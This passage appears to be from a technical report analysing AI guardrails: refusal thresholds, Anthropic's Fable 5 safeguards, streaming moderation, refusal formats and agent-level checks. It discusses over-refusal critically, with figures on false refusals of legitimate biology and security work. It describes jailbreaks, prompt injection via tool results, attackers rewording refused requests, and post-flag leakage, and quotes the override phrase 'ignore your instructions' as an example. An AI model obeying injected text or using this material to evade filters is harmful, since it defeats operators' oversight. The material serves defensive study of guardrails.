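| 0.1% | 95 | 1,000 | 9% |
| 0.01% | 85 | 100 | 46% |
| 0.001% | 68 | 10 | 87% |

As the false refusal rate falls, each further reduction misses far more attacks per false refusal avoided. Lowering the rate from 1 percent to 0.1 percent avoids 9,000 false refusals and misses about four more attacks, or more than 2,000 fewer false refusals per extra missed attack. Lowering it from 0.01 to 0.001 percent avoids only about five per extra missed attack. Whether either trade is worthwhile depends on how much worse a missed attack is than a false refusal.

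### The cost rule

Decision theory gives a rule for this. Let *p* be the probability that a request is malicious, C_false the cost of refusing a benign request and C_miss the cost of letting a malicious one through. If the guardrail blocks the request, it makes a mistake only when the request is benign, so the expected cost is (1 − *p*) × C_false. If it lets the request through, the expected cost is *p* × C_miss. Blocking is cheaper when

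*p* × C_miss > (1 − *p*) × C_false,

and solving for *p* gives

*p* > C_false / (C_false + C_miss).

If a missed attack and a false refusal are equally bad, the guardrail should block any request that is more likely to be malicious than benign. If a missed attack is 1,000 times as bad, the guardrail should block any request whose probability of being malicious is above 1/1,001, or about 0.1 percent. That includes a request that is 99.8 percent likely to be benign.

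The rule requires a true probability, but a moderator's score usually isn't one, because malicious requests make up a far larger share of training data than of real traffic. Suppose half the training examples were malicious and a request scores 0.91, which means odds of about 10 to 1 that it is malicious. If only one request in 10,000 is malicious in real traffic, the odds there are 10,000 times lower, or about 1 to 1,000. That is a probability of about 0.1 percent, which is the rule's threshold for a cost ratio of 1,000, so a developer who accepts that ratio should set this moderator to refuse at scores of about 0.91 and above.

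Developers often choose the false-positive rate they can tolerate on a sample of benign traffic instead of calculating the threshold from the harm of each kind of error. Cunningham and colleagues, for example, tested probes at a rate of 0.1 percent. This choice still implies a ratio between the harm of a missed attack and the harm of a false refusal, but developers don't have to state or defend it.

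Pfister, Volhejn and colleagues (2025), in *Gandalf the Red*, write the trade as a quantity for the developer to maximize:

V = (1 − λ) × Q + λ × R.

Q measures security as the share of attackers who never get an attack through, and R measures usefulness as the share of legitimate sessions that finish without a block. Blocking everything makes Q perfect and R zero. The weight λ, between 0 and 1, is how much the developer values usefulness relative to security. In the example above, if each session contains one request, a developer who considers a miss 1,000 times as bad as a false refusal would set λ to about 0.91. Most of the weight still goes on R because benign requests outnumber attacks by 10,000 to one.

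### Disputed costs

The arithmetic is sound, but the answer depends on numbers nobody has measured. The next table applies the rule to the same invented moderator with three different cost ratios.

| Cost of a miss, counted in false refusals | Block above this probability of harm | False refusals per million requests | Attacks caught, of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1% | 420 | 92 |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 2,160 | 97 |
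| 10,000 | 0.01% | 8,950 | 99 |

Reasonable people could easily differ by a factor of ten over how bad a missed attack is. In the table, raising that estimate from 1,000 to 10,000 adds about 6,800 false refusals and catches about two more attacks. The harm from a false refusal is just as uncertain because it depends on what the user loses. Someone with an idle question loses a minute, while a company whose agent stops in the middle of a repair may lose a day. If refused requests go to a weaker model instead, a false refusal does less harm, so the rule favors a lower threshold.

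False refusals and missed attacks also harm different people. A developer hears from customers about false refusals, but the victims of a missed attack may never learn that an AI model was involved. The developer may also face bad publicity or government action that bears little relation to the damage an attack does.

### Different harms, different lines

The right balance between missed attacks and false refusals depends on the kind of request. After redeploying Claude Fable 5 in July 2026, Anthropic published a list that sorts cybersecurity requests into four classes. Prohibited uses, such as ransomware and sabotage of power or water systems, help attackers far more than defenders. High-risk dual uses, such as writing exploits, are part of legitimate security work but closely resemble attacks. Low-risk dual uses, such as scanning publicly accessible systems, tend to be defensive. Benign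 uses include debugging, analyzing logs and fixing known flaws. Anthropic aims to block all requests in the first two classes and none in the benign class. It expects to allow many low-risk requests but still blocks "a large fraction" of them.

Under the cost rule, missing a ransomware request does great harm, while false refusals do little because few innocent people ask for ransomware. The threshold is harder to set for finding software vulnerabilities because defenders constantly need to do it. In its July list, Anthropic calls for blocking searches for vulnerabilities that other widely available AI models can't easily find, and treats other vulnerability searches as low risk.

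So the harm from a missed attack changes over time. Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a severe flaw, made public in December 2021, in widely used software. Under Anthropic's draft scale for rating jailbreaks (techniques for getting around a model's safeguards), a technique that led a model to find Log4Shell before anyone else knew of it would count as serious. The same technique would score zero today, because every scanner detects the flaw. A threshold that was right at a model's launch can therefore become too strict within months as rival models catch up, even if the model and its users haven't changed.

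### Attackers who adapt

The rare-attack example treated each of its 100 malicious requests as coming from someone who tried once and gave up. Real attackers reword refused requests and try again. If every attempt had an independent 5 percent chance of getting through, an attacker would have a better than even chance of succeeding within 14 tries. Real attempts aren't independent, since variants of a failed attack often fail for the same reason, but an attacker who learns from refusals can also raise the chance with each try. For this reason, Pfister and colleagues measure security per attacker rather than per attack. They collected 279,000 attacks through Gandalf, an online game in which players try to trick a language model into revealing a password and can use each reply to improve the next attempt.

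The probabilities in the cost rule also become less accurate as attackers adapt. Once attackers learn which requests a guardrail passes, they make their own look similar. Anthropic gives this as a reason for caution in biology, where sophisticated attackers know how to present dangerous work as ordinary research. Requests just below the threshold therefore become more dangerous over time, so the developer needs to check the threshold regularly against new attacks.

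Pfister and colleagues recommend three ways to get more security for a given burden on users. The first is to narrow what the application does, for example by having a customer-service bot decline every question on other subjects. The second is to use the session's history to limit the number of flags allowed per session, since one flag may be an accident but a run of them suggests an attacker. The third is to combine several unrelated defenses and search for the combination with the highest V.

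Blocking a request whenever any one defense flags it increases security but usually also increases false refusals. If two filters in a row are each 98 percent reliable, about 96 percent of benign requests pass both. A reader commenting on Loukides's article gave 96 percent as the pair's overall reliability, but that figure applies only to benign requests. An attack also has to get past both filters, and if their mistakes were independent, only 0.04 percent of attacks would succeed. The second filter would therefore roughly double false refusals and cut missed attacks by a factor of fifty. In practice, the reduction in missed attacks is smaller because filters trained on similar data tend to miss the same attacks.

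### The safety margin

When a miss is much worse than a false refusal, the developer blocks many requests that are probably harmless under the cost rule. If a miss is 1,000 times worse, these are the requests with a 0.1 to 50 percent probability of harm. Anthropic calls this band the safety margin. In its post on redeploying Fable 5, Anthropic says that a request has to look very clearly safe to get through, and that it made the margin much larger for this model than for any earlier one.

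Under this rule, a margin can also grow to cover a whole subject. If one request in 10,000 is malicious, any cost ratio above 10,000 puts the threshold below the probability of harm for an average request, so only requests that look safer than average get through. Someone who believes that a single missed request could contribute to a biological weapon might well choose a ratio in the millions, which would block nearly all of biology. This reasoning is weak because a large enough guess at C_miss justifies blocking almost anything, and no data exist to check the guess.

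Anthropic's second reason for the margin is that it limits what jailbreaks can reach. Many jailbreaks unlock only one narrow behavior. If the guardrail starts blocking well before requests become dangerous, a technique that gets slightly past it reaches only material in the margin. Anthropic says all the Fable 5 jailbreaks reported by the end of June 2026 were of this kind. The argument is reasonable, but it relies on the company's own judgment of where the danger starts.

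### Fable 5's moving boundary

Anthropic moved this boundary with Fable 5, which it released on June 9, 2026. It also released Mythos 5, the same model with some safeguards lifted, to a small group of vetted organizations. Fable 5's filters covered cybersecurity, biology, chemistry and attempts to copy the model by training another on its answers. They blocked almost all biology queries, and flagged requests went to the weaker Claude Opus 4.8 instead. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* says the filters are almost certainly stricter than those of any other frontier model and illustrates this with the question "What is protein?"

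Anthropic reported that the safeguards triggered in under 5 percent of sessions on average. *Claude Fable 5*, a post by the security company CovertSwarm, objects that for people who work in security, "that 5% is the job." Independent testers also found that triggers were concentrated in certain tasks, and *Claude's Benchmark Problems* charts a fallback rate of 100 percent on one test, ProgramBench.

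The evidence on missed attacks came from adversarial tests. An outside partner sent Fable 5 harmful requests about planning cyberattacks, developing exploits and evading defenses, with and without 30 publicly known jailbreak techniques, and the model complied with none of them. More than 1,000 hours of testing in a bug bounty program, which pays outsiders to find flaws, turned up no universal jailbreak (one that unlocks a wide range of harmful behavior), though the UK's AI Security Institute made progress toward one in a brief test. These results suggest that the guardrail was hard to bypass, but they don't show what share of malicious requests it missed in ordinary use.

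On June 12 the US government placed export controls on both models after learning that the Amazon researchers had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality, so it suspended both models for everyone. Fable 5 returned on July 1 with the new moderator, which flagged routine coding and debugging more often. The moderator's detection rate of over 99 percent applied only to the reported technique, and Anthropic published no rate for attacks in general.

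This change is hard to justify under the cost rule if C_miss covers only the harm an attacker could do. Anthropic says the technique led Fable 5 to identify some vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code demonstrating an exploit. Several weaker models could find the same vulnerabilities, and even the small Claude Haiku 4.5 could write the same demonstration, so a miss of this kind would have given attackers almost nothing new. The stricter moderator makes more sense if C_miss also included another suspension. Anthropic doesn't give this reason, although it says it worked closely with the government on the new moderator.

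In August, by contrast, Anthropic loosened the moderator's limits on biology. It rewrote the rules to describe exempt benign uses in detail, consulted internal and external experts, and retrained the moderator. Biology-related fallbacks fell by about 85 percent in Anthropic's tests. Fable 5 could now help people interpret lab results, understand symptoms and study biology, and give doctors and nurses more support. Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to a weaker model, by then Opus 5, so Anthropic acknowledged that Fable 5 was not yet usable for professional biology research or drug development.

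Anthropic's August post applies the 85 percent reduction to all biology-related fallbacks, but its later description is narrower. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1*, published in September with the next version of the model, says that the safeguards fire 85 percent less often on benign requests about elementary biology and medicine. The August figure is a change in the flag rate, while the September figure is a change in the false-positive rate on the easiest questions. Both can be true, but the September figure leaves out the professional researchers whose requests the moderator still blocks.

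Fable 5.1's safeguards also produced 60 percent fewer false positives in cybersecurity, according to the same announcement. Part of the reduction came from a policy change that let the model search for vulnerabilities, though not write exploits for them. Allowing a previously blocked task reduces interventions even if the moderator gets no better at telling attacks from ordinary work. Anthropic doesn't say how much of the 60 percent came from the policy change.

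Elsewhere in the announcement, however, 60 percent is the average drop in interventions per Claude Code session compared with Fable 5's previous safeguards. If those were the July safeguards, the drop is measured from a raised level. For example, if the July change had increased interventions by half, a 60 percent cut would leave them only 40 percent below their level at launch. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the new model does confirm that false positives were lower than at Fable 5's launch. It adds that the safeguards were still more likely to trigger than those of Opus 5, and that Anthropic had chosen a wider safety margin because the new model was better at hacking.

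The remaining safeguards seem to lower performance on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of coding agents, where Mythos 5.1 scored 60.9 percent and Fable 5.1 scored 55.8 percent. They are the same model with different safeguards, so the restrictions probably account for most of the five-point gap, although some of it could be chance. When the safeguards intervened, a weaker model took over the task, so the gap would presumably have been larger if the guardrail had refused instead.

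Fable 5.2 followed on November 9, again with strong safeguards for cybersecurity and biology. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), organizations doing beneficial work in those fields can apply to use Mythos through recently expanded verification programs. When a hired security tester and a criminal send the same request, no refusal threshold can separate them, but checking who is asking can help.

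None of the announcements from June to September reports how the rate of missed detections changed. In September Anthropic said testing had found no evidence of a jailbreak of critical severity, but that isn't a detection rate. Outsiders therefore can't tell how much of the fall in false positives came from better moderators and how much came from letting more attacks through.

### Who paid for the tuning

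Anthropic launched with such a broad filter so that it could release Fable 5 sooner. A moderator that separates benign from dangerous biology takes repeated rounds of training and testing, and Anthropic estimated that waiting for one would have delayed the model by weeks or months. Blocking nearly all of biology let people working outside biology use the model in the meantime. In August, Anthropic said it had known that the false positives would frustrate biology users and had accepted them because misuse in biology could be catastrophic.

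The objection is that users had to put up with unfinished work. They also supplied some of the data for finishing it, because at launch Anthropic began keeping all traffic on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for 30 days, partly to find and reduce false positives. Loukides, who had trouble with a different Claude model, Sonnet 5, argues that a tool with unknown limits is much less useful than one whose limits are stated. Users can't tell in advance what a guardrail will accept, and the company can change what it accepts at any time. Loukides gives the example of a hobby program that tests large numbers for primality, which a future moderator might mistake for an attack on cryptography.

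Anthropic's argument is fairly strong for biologists in June. The fallback gave them Opus 4.8, the same model they would have had during a delay, so they lost little compared with waiting, while people in other fields gained a better model. The argument is much weaker for the programmers whose routine work the July moderator began to flag. They had briefly had access to a version that flagged their work less, and according to Anthropic, weaker models could already do what the blocked technique had made Fable 5 do.

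## Stopping generation and returning the refusal

Once a score passes the threshold, the service that runs the model has to cut off the answer and send something in its place. Suppose a programmer asks a coding assistant why a login page crashes when someone types a very long password. The assistant's program sends the question to the AI company, where the moderator gives it a low score, so the model begins to answer. The company streams the answer, sending it in small chunks as the model writes, and the moderator keeps scoring. The score passes the threshold at the fourth sentence, which explains how the long password overwrites memory. The company stops the model and ends the stream with a short record that marks a refusal. The assistant's program reads the record, removes the first three sentences from the screen and shows the message "This request was declined."

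### Before, during or after the answer

Checking a request before the model writes anything delays the first word by the length of one check, and if the request is stopped then, no output leaks. Varshney (2026), answering a developer on Microsoft's support forum, explains that the Azure OpenAI service's filter examines every request before the model responds. In the password example, this check would have passed the question, because only the answer looked dangerous.

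The company can instead hold back the whole answer, check it once and then release it. This also leaks nothing, and the moderator can judge the full text. According to *Predict, Don't React* (2026), most deployed guardrails work on complete text. The drawback is that readers see nothing until the whole answer has been generated and checked. In timing tests of *SentGuard*, the moderator that scores an answer after each sentence, the average answer had 160 tokens and one check took 36 milliseconds. At 40 tokens per second, generating that answer would take four seconds, so the check would add little to the wait. A 2,000-token answer would take 50 seconds.

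Checking output as it streams lets the user start reading almost immediately, but the developer has to decide whether to show each chunk before the moderator has judged it. AWS's *Configure streaming response behavior to filter content* describes two options on Bedrock, Amazon's service for running AI models. In the default synchronous mode, Bedrock holds each chunk until the scan finishes. In asynchronous mode, it sends chunks immediately and scans them in the background, so the user may see harmful text before the block takes effect. For agents on Bedrock, the default interval between checks is 50 characters, according to AWS's *StreamingConfigurations* (2026). A longer interval reduces the number of checks but makes each chunk larger.

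If the model paused for each 36-millisecond check, SentGuard's average answer, which had 16 chunks of about ten tokens, would take 576 milliseconds longer. SentGuard avoids most of this delay by letting the model write the next chunk, hidden from the reader, while the moderator checks the last one. At 160 tokens per second or slower, a chunk takes at least 62.5 milliseconds to write, which is longer than the check, so only the final check adds delay. At 320 tokens per second, the model gets ahead of the moderator, and the total delay rises to 102.5 milliseconds. These estimates come from replaying finished answers, so a busy live service might be slower.

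Repeated checks also take more computation. *From Judgment to Interference* (2025) points out that partial checks usually reprocess the answer so far at each step. A moderator that checks a 160-token answer every ten tokens, starting over each time, reads 1,360 tokens in total. Anthropic's output classifier avoids this by storing its intermediate results. Stopping early saves computation because the model doesn't finish the answer. SentGuard flagged harmful answers after the model had written between 5 and 27 percent of them, depending on the test set.

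The table assumes that the moderator does eventually flag the harmful text.

| Moment of the check | Delay for the reader | Harmful text the reader may see |
|---|---|---|
| Before any output | One check of the prompt | None |
| During streaming, holding each chunk | From one check in total to one per chunk | Earlier chunks that seemed harmless on their own |
| During streaming, sending chunks at once | None | Whatever arrives before the check finishes |
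| After the whole answer | The full writing time plus one check | None |

### Why a streaming stop is final

*Withholding the Completing Chunk* (Frost, 2026) argues that a filter must decide before releasing the chunk that completes a forbidden pattern, because a company can't recall text that has already reached the user. A filter that finds the pattern one chunk later has failed, even if its verdict is correct.

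Sharma and colleagues note that their system can't retract a decision to stop either, because the user never sees the rest of the answer. Unlike a moderator that reads the complete answer, a streaming moderator that stops at an alarming opening can't let a reassuring ending outweigh it. In the password example, the fifth sentence might have explained how to fix the crash.

Frost gives a small example of the problem, a filter that blocks any answer containing both the words "color" and "shape". Suppose the model has already written "color" and the next chunk is "shape". The filter withholds that chunk, even though the next letter could have been an "s" and the rule doesn't cover "shapes". Waiting for one more letter would show whether the rule applies, but it would delay the text. Frost's filter therefore acts on the text so far, even though some continuations would have made the block a mistake.

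Predicting the rest of the answer is harder for a moderator that looks for meaning, and developers train for it in different ways. *Predict, Don't React* contrasts the streaming version of Qwen3Guard, which is trained to find the first token at which an answer becomes unsafe, with its own moderator, StreamGuard, which forecasts how harmful the likely continuations are. Forecasting can stop an attack earlier, but it can also cut off an answer because of something the model would never have written.

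Moderators that do well on complete answers can do badly on partial ones. The SentGuard paper tested WildGuard on StreamSafe, its own collection of answers, many of which include the model's reasoning. On complete answers, WildGuard scored 95.4 out of 100 on a measure that combines precision and detection rate. When it judged the answers sentence by sentence, it flagged 45 percent of the safe ones at some point. On XSTest, the set of harmless prompts that sound dangerous, it flagged only about 6 percent. SentGuard, which was trained on partial answers, wrongly flagged 7.4 percent on average across five test sets. SentGuard has an advantage on StreamSafe because its training examples came from the same collection, but 45 percent is still too high for WildGuard to be used sentence by sentence on such text.

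Part of the difficulty is that every check is another chance to stop a safe answer. If each check had an independent 0.5 percent chance of a false alarm, 16 checks would stop about 8 percent of safe answers, and 160 checks, one per token, would stop about 55 percent. The increase is smaller in practice because the checks aren't independent: each covers mostly the same text as the one before. Still, a streaming moderator needs a much lower false-alarm rate per check than one that judges each answer once.

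### Text that arrives after the flag

Correctly flagging an answer doesn't help if the system keeps returning text. Sharma and colleagues invited 405 people to attack an early version of Anthropic's classifiers, offering up to $15,000 for a technique that got answers to ten forbidden questions about weapons. One report initially appeared to have succeeded, but the researchers traced it to the software fault mentioned earlier, which let up to 128 tokens through after the output classifier had flagged the answer.

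That is roughly 100 words of English, enough for several steps of a procedure. Anthropic attributed the result to the deployment software and didn't count it as a universal jailbreak. This is a fair assessment of the classifiers, which had worked. But an attacker gets the same text whichever part fails, so a developer needs to test what the user sees as well as what the moderator flags. Sharma and colleagues reach the same conclusion.

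Asynchronous filters allow a similar leak by design. Microsoft guarantees that Azure's asynchronous filter will signal a violation within about 1,000 characters of the offending text. At a typical four characters per token, that is about 250 tokens, twice the leak in Anthropic's test. Microsoft (2023) limited this option to approved customers because harmful text might get through. Developers may still want it to fix slow streaming. AI SDK's *Azure OpenAI Slow to Stream*, a troubleshooting page for a programming toolkit, describes complaints that Azure's text arrives slowly and in big chunks, and some users report that turning on the asynchronous filter fixes this.

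### What the calling program receives

Every reply sent over the web carries a status code. A code of 200 means success, codes in the 400s usually mean a problem with the request, and codes in the 500s mean the server failed. Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* explains that a refusal by the moderator arrives as a normal response with code 200 and the stop reason "refusal".

The record also has a category for the policy area involved: cybersecurity, biology, help with building competing AI models, attempts to extract the model's reasoning, or general harms. The category can be empty because some refusals don't fit any of these, so Anthropic advises programmers to check the stop reason instead. It also warns them not to write software that depends on the wording of the explanation, which may change.

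If the moderator stops the request before any output, the response contains no text. If it stops the answer partway through, the program has already received some text, which Anthropic says to treat as incomplete and discard. The partial text may contain the start of something harmful. Even if harmless, it may be misleading, like half of a computer program or a list of drug interactions that ends too soon.

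Anthropic uses a slightly different format for Managed Agents, its hosted service for running agents. In this format, a refused turn can have the stop reason "end_turn", which normally means that the model finished. The program must also check a second field for the word "refusal", or it may mistake an interrupted job for a completed one.

Azure returns error code 400 if its filter blocks the prompt. If the filter blocks the answer, Azure returns code 200 and ends the response with the finish reason "content_filter".

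These choices affect whether anyone notices the refusals. Companies commonly monitor their software by counting error codes and setting an alarm for when the count rises. Anthropic's refusals never appear in that count, so a change in the moderator could block a tenth of a company's requests without registering any errors. On Azure, the count includes blocked prompts but not blocked answers. The problem is worse for batches of requests submitted to run later, because Anthropic marks each refused item as "succeeded". Anthropic advises recording refusals as a separate signal.

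One reason to return code 200 with a refusal is that the service worked as designed. Another is that many programs automatically repeat a request after a server error, and the same model will usually refuse it again.

### Clearing the flagged turn

Anthropic instructs developers to remove or rephrase the turn that triggered a refusal, or to clear the whole history, before continuing the conversation. Otherwise the refusals will continue.

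This is probably because each call includes the whole conversation, so the flagged passage goes back to the moderator with every new message. If the programmer in the example followed the refused question with "Thanks, now rename this file", the moderator would score the password exchange again. A program that saved the partial answer would send that back too.

Removing one turn loses less than clearing everything, but the program has to know which turn to remove, and the refusal record doesn't identify it. The latest message is a natural guess, but a moderator that reads the whole conversation may have reacted to several turns together. Anthropic's sample code deletes the entire history, which is simpler. This does no harm to someone who has asked a single question, but after an hour of work on a project, it removes every instruction and decision the model was relying on, unless the program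 has saved them elsewhere.

### Who pays for a refusal

When a refusal comes before any output, Anthropic charges nothing if the category is cybersecurity or general harms, or if it is empty, but charges for the prompt if the category is biology, competing AI models or reasoning extraction. When the moderator stops an answer partway through, the customer pays for the prompt and the text already streamed, whatever the category. All refusals count toward the customer's rate limits, which cap how much the customer can send in a given period.

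Anthropic gives two reasons for charging for refusals in three categories: it wants to disrupt large-scale attempts to get around its safeguards, and, as of September 2026, it measures low volumes of false positives in those categories. The second reason implies that false refusals in cybersecurity are still too common for Anthropic to bill customers for them. But the rate of false refusals could be high even in the three categories, because if customers send few requests in a category, the moderator could wrongly refuse a large share of them and still produce few false refusals in total.

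Charging for refused requests probably deters attackers only slightly. The refused request in Anthropic's example has 412 input tokens, a small expense even for someone who tries hundreds of versions. The charge can matter more to an honest customer with a long conversation. If a coding assistant sends 50,000 tokens of history and the moderator stops the answer after 300 tokens, the customer pays for all 50,300 and has to discard the partial answer. A customer who then sends the request to another model pays for that attempt too.

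Microsoft charges for evaluating a blocked prompt. If the filter stops the answer, Microsoft charges for the prompt and the text generated up to that point.

| | Anthropic | Azure OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Stop before any output | Code 200, stop reason "refusal", no text | Code 400 |
| Stop during the answer | Code 200, stop reason "refusal", partial text | Code 200, finish reason "content_filter" |
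| Charge for an early stop | The prompt, in three categories only | The prompt |
| Charge for a later stop | The prompt and the text so far | The prompt and the text so far |

### The wording of the message

The company that built the application decides what the user reads. It can show Anthropic's one-sentence explanation, write its own message or give no reason. User studies generally find that people prefer refusals with an explanation or an alternative, according to *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (2025).

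In one of the larger studies, *Let Them Down Easy!*, Zheng, Hu and colleagues (2025) gave 480 people in the United States eight requests each, along with a harmless or malicious motive to imagine. One request was for classic jokes, either for a coffee-table book or to rework into something offensive. Participants then read a prepared answer and rated it on several seven-point scales. The answer was a bare refusal, a refusal with a reason, a refusal that offered related help, a partial answer with only general information, or a full answer.

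People liked full answers best and bare refusals least. Giving a reason or offering other help improved the ratings somewhat, and refusals that gave a reason were rated especially well on transparency. Partial answers did best among the alternatives to a full answer, with less than half the negative effect of a bare refusal on measures such as helpfulness and satisfaction. The imagined motive made almost no difference to the ratings. Whether the answer matched what the participant expected mattered most.

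Zheng and colleagues defined partial answers as deliberately vague replies that seem cooperative and never state that the model is refusing, so some participants may have rated them well because they didn't realize the model was withholding anything. A person who notices the gap can ask again, but a program will treat a vague answer with no refusal code as complete. The participants were playing a role and saw only one reply to each request, so the study can't show how people react when a refusal interrupts work they care about.

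A predefined refusal can't be a partial answer, because the developer writes it before seeing the request. To give a partial answer, the guardrail would have to send the request back to a model with instructions to answer cautiously. *A Self-Evolving Multi-Agent Framework Defense against LLM Jailbreak Attacks* (Hu and Hooi, 2026) describes a system that does something like this, refusing high-risk requests outright and giving moderate-risk ones a softer refusal.

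A reason is easier to add, but it seems to help only when refusals are rare. Nahar, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"*, showed 599 people answers to 18 questions, including either two or four refusals depending on the group. With two refusals, adding a short reason raised satisfaction with the refusals from 1.23 to 1.91 on a five-point scale. With four, it rose only from 1.24 to 1.41, which could be due to chance. These refusals cited missing or conflicting information, not possible harm, so the result may not carry over to guardrails. If it does, adding a reason will do little to satisfy security professionals whose work triggers the moderator every day.

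User ratings are useful for choosing between two ways of refusing, but a developer can't use either study to decide when to refuse. Zheng and colleagues' participants preferred full answers even when they were imagining a malicious motive. Nahar and colleagues' participants were more satisfied with false answers than with refusals, although they rated the false answers as less accurate than true ones.

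The kind of reason given may also matter. In Li and colleagues' comparison of 16 models, 70 percent of the refusals that the models wrote themselves gave an ethical reason, 23 percent gave none, and 6 percent cited the model's rules. Giving an ethical reason often amounts to telling users that they asked for something wrong, which is a false accusation when the refusal is a mistake. Anthropic's predefined sentence avoids this by describing a possible consequence, that the request "could enable cyber harm", rather than the user's intentions.

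### Reasons as clues for attackers

The main argument against detailed reasons is that attackers can use them to probe the filter. A message that quoted the offending passage would help the programmer with the login page reword the question, but it would help an attacker in the same way. Li and colleagues acknowledge a related risk in their own work, that a detailed account of how models refuse could help adversaries. Frost does not claim that a filter based on fixed patterns would still work if its rules became public.

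The strength of the argument depends on how much the message reveals. Attackers can already tell from any visible refusal that an attempt failed. Naming the category adds little, since people who ask for malware already know the request was for malware. Showing the moderator's score would add much more, because attackers could see whether each new version was getting closer to the threshold. None of these studies measured how much this information helps attackers in practice.

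Vague messages also burden honest users more than determined attackers, who can keep trying new versions. The programmer, who has one question and doesn't want to experiment, may conclude that the assistant can't discuss passwords at all. A developer can reduce this burden without revealing anything about a particular decision by naming the category and linking to a general list of what the policy allows.

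## Where the checks sit in an agent's loop

Each pass through an agent's loop adds a tool call and a tool result, so developers can place a moderator at four points: on the user's instruction, on each tool call before it runs, on what the tools return, and on the whole record of steps before the agent replies.

A check on the instruction alone misses harmful actions that follow from harmless requests, such as when a user asks an agent to free up disk space and it deletes the only backup. It also misses malicious text that arrives later in a tool result. *AgentDojo* (2024), an early test of prompt injection, gives agents 97 ordinary tasks, such as reading email and arranging travel, and plants attacks in the material their tools return. In tasks that involved the web and the chat program Slack, the attacks succeeded 92 percent of the time against GPT-4o, then one of the most capable models.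 A moderator that read only the users' requests would have missed these attacks because the requests were harmless.

Suppose an office worker asks an assistant to summarize 50 unread emails, one of which is phishing. The phishing email claims to come from the IT department, tells the reader to ignore yesterday's notice about passwords, and asks them to sign in through a link before noon. The sender wants to fool a person and has probably never thought about AI agents, so the email isn't a prompt injection, though a careless agent might still open the link. A good assistant would summarize the other 49 emails and warn the worker about this one.

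### The user's instruction

A moderator that reads the request before any tool runs can stop a malicious user before the agent changes anything. *SingGuard-NSFA* (2026), from a team at the Chinese company Ant Group, makes this check the main defense because an agent's actions can be irreversible. Stopping early also saves the cost of running the agent. The team's moderator looks for five kinds of dangerous request, including data theft, malicious code and destructive commands. In its fast mode, a check takes 45 to 57 milliseconds, which a user wouldn't notice. In a slower mode, the moderator writes out its reasoning first and takes 3.6 to 7.2 seconds.

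The false-positive rates here are calculated from the precision and detection rates the team reports. On the team's own test of 63,431 requests, the largest model's fast mode flagged about 5 percent of the benign ones. On 3,435 requests adapted from other researchers' agent tests, it flagged about 37 percent of the benign ones. The slower mode did only a little better, at about 4 and 33 percent.

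The adapted test may exaggerate the problem. To make stand-alone requests, the team extracted injected instructions from tool results, and seven language models voted on whether each was risky. The models did not have information about where an instruction came from, so some of their labels are debatable. Still, the jump from 5 to 37 percent is large enough that a developer should probably test a moderator on the agent's own traffic before letting it refuse requests.

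Some moderators at this point check whether a request fits the agent's job. *Persona Guardrail* (2026) describes one that compares each request with the agent's "functional boundary", a description of what the agent is for. The system builds that description from the agent's code, its use in practice and current security knowledge. An email assistant with such a check would refuse a request for ransomware because the request has nothing to do with email. It might also refuse to help a worker with a spreadsheet attached to a message. The boundary has to change as people find new legitimate uses. One option the researchers tested, a classifier trained on examples for each agent, did worse when the boundary changed and needed periodic retraining.

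"Summarize my unread email" correctly passes either kind of check. The moderator hasn't processed the phishing message, so it can't flag it. A false alarm would be more likely if the worker had asked, "Which of these are phishing scams?", because that request mentions a crime.

The SingGuard team limited its moderator to risks visible in a single message. By the team's count, that covers 8 of the 17 agent threats on a list from OWASP, a nonprofit that publishes security guidance. The others involve several steps, several agents, or the system around the model, so making this check more accurate would not let it cover them.

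### Material that tools return

A moderator can also check each web page, file or email before the agent's model reads it. If the moderator detects an injection, the guardrail can keep the text from reaching the model.

The delay from each check depends on the type of moderator. In timings from 2024, small injection detectors took about 15 milliseconds per text and GPT-4o took about 7.9 seconds. At those speeds, checking 50 emails one after another would take less than a second with a small detector and more than six minutes with GPT-4o.

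False alarms add up, as they do with repeated checks on a streaming answer. If a detector wrongly flags one innocent email in 100 and its mistakes are independent, it has about a 40 percent chance of flagging at least one of 50 innocent emails. A false alarm rate that sounds low for a chatbot can therefore interrupt a large share of an agent's jobs.

In the example, the detector may well flag the phishing email because it tells the reader to ignore something and act at once. The email is malicious, but the agent can summarize it safely, and the worker would benefit from a warning. If the guardrail stops the whole run, the worker gets neither the summary nor the warning, and the phishing email is still in the inbox.

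### Mention and use

A detector that reacts to wording will flag "ignore your instructions" both when an attacker hides it in a web page as an order and when a security newsletter prints it as an example. Philosophers call this the distinction between using words and mentioning them. Security reports, bug reports and emails that warn colleagues about a scam can all contain malicious text without attacking the agent that reads them.

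*InjecGuard* (Li and Liu, 2024) introduces NotInject, a test of a simpler version of this mistake. A detector that has learned to react to the word "ignore", for instance, will flag a programmer who asks whether to ignore a warning in some code. To build the test, the researchers picked out words that ranked much higher by frequency in known injections than in ordinary requests. A language model and three people with security expertise then removed words that had no real link to attacks. GPT-4o-mini wrote 339 harmless sentences containing one, two or three of the remaining words, and the researchers reviewed the sentences by hand.

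The table shows their results. The detection rates come from two separate collections of attacks.

| Moderator | NotInject sentences wrongly flagged | Attacks detected | Time per check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt Guard (Meta) | 99.1% | 97.1% | 15 ms |
| Deepset | 94.7% | 91.5% | 15 ms |
| Fmops | 94.4% | 93.5% | 4 ms |
| ProtectAI v2 | 43.4% | 48.6% | 16 ms |
| GPT-4o | 13.3% | 79.1% | 7,907 ms |
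| InjecGuard | 12.7% | 77.4% | 15 ms |
| Lakera Guard | 12.4% | 53.2% | 710 ms |
| Llama Guard 3 | 0.3% | 28.3% | 787 ms |

The three detectors with the highest detection rates flagged nearly every harmless sentence that contained trigger words, and they also flagged 65 to 73 percent of ordinary benign inputs. Llama Guard 3 made almost no false alarms but missed most attacks.

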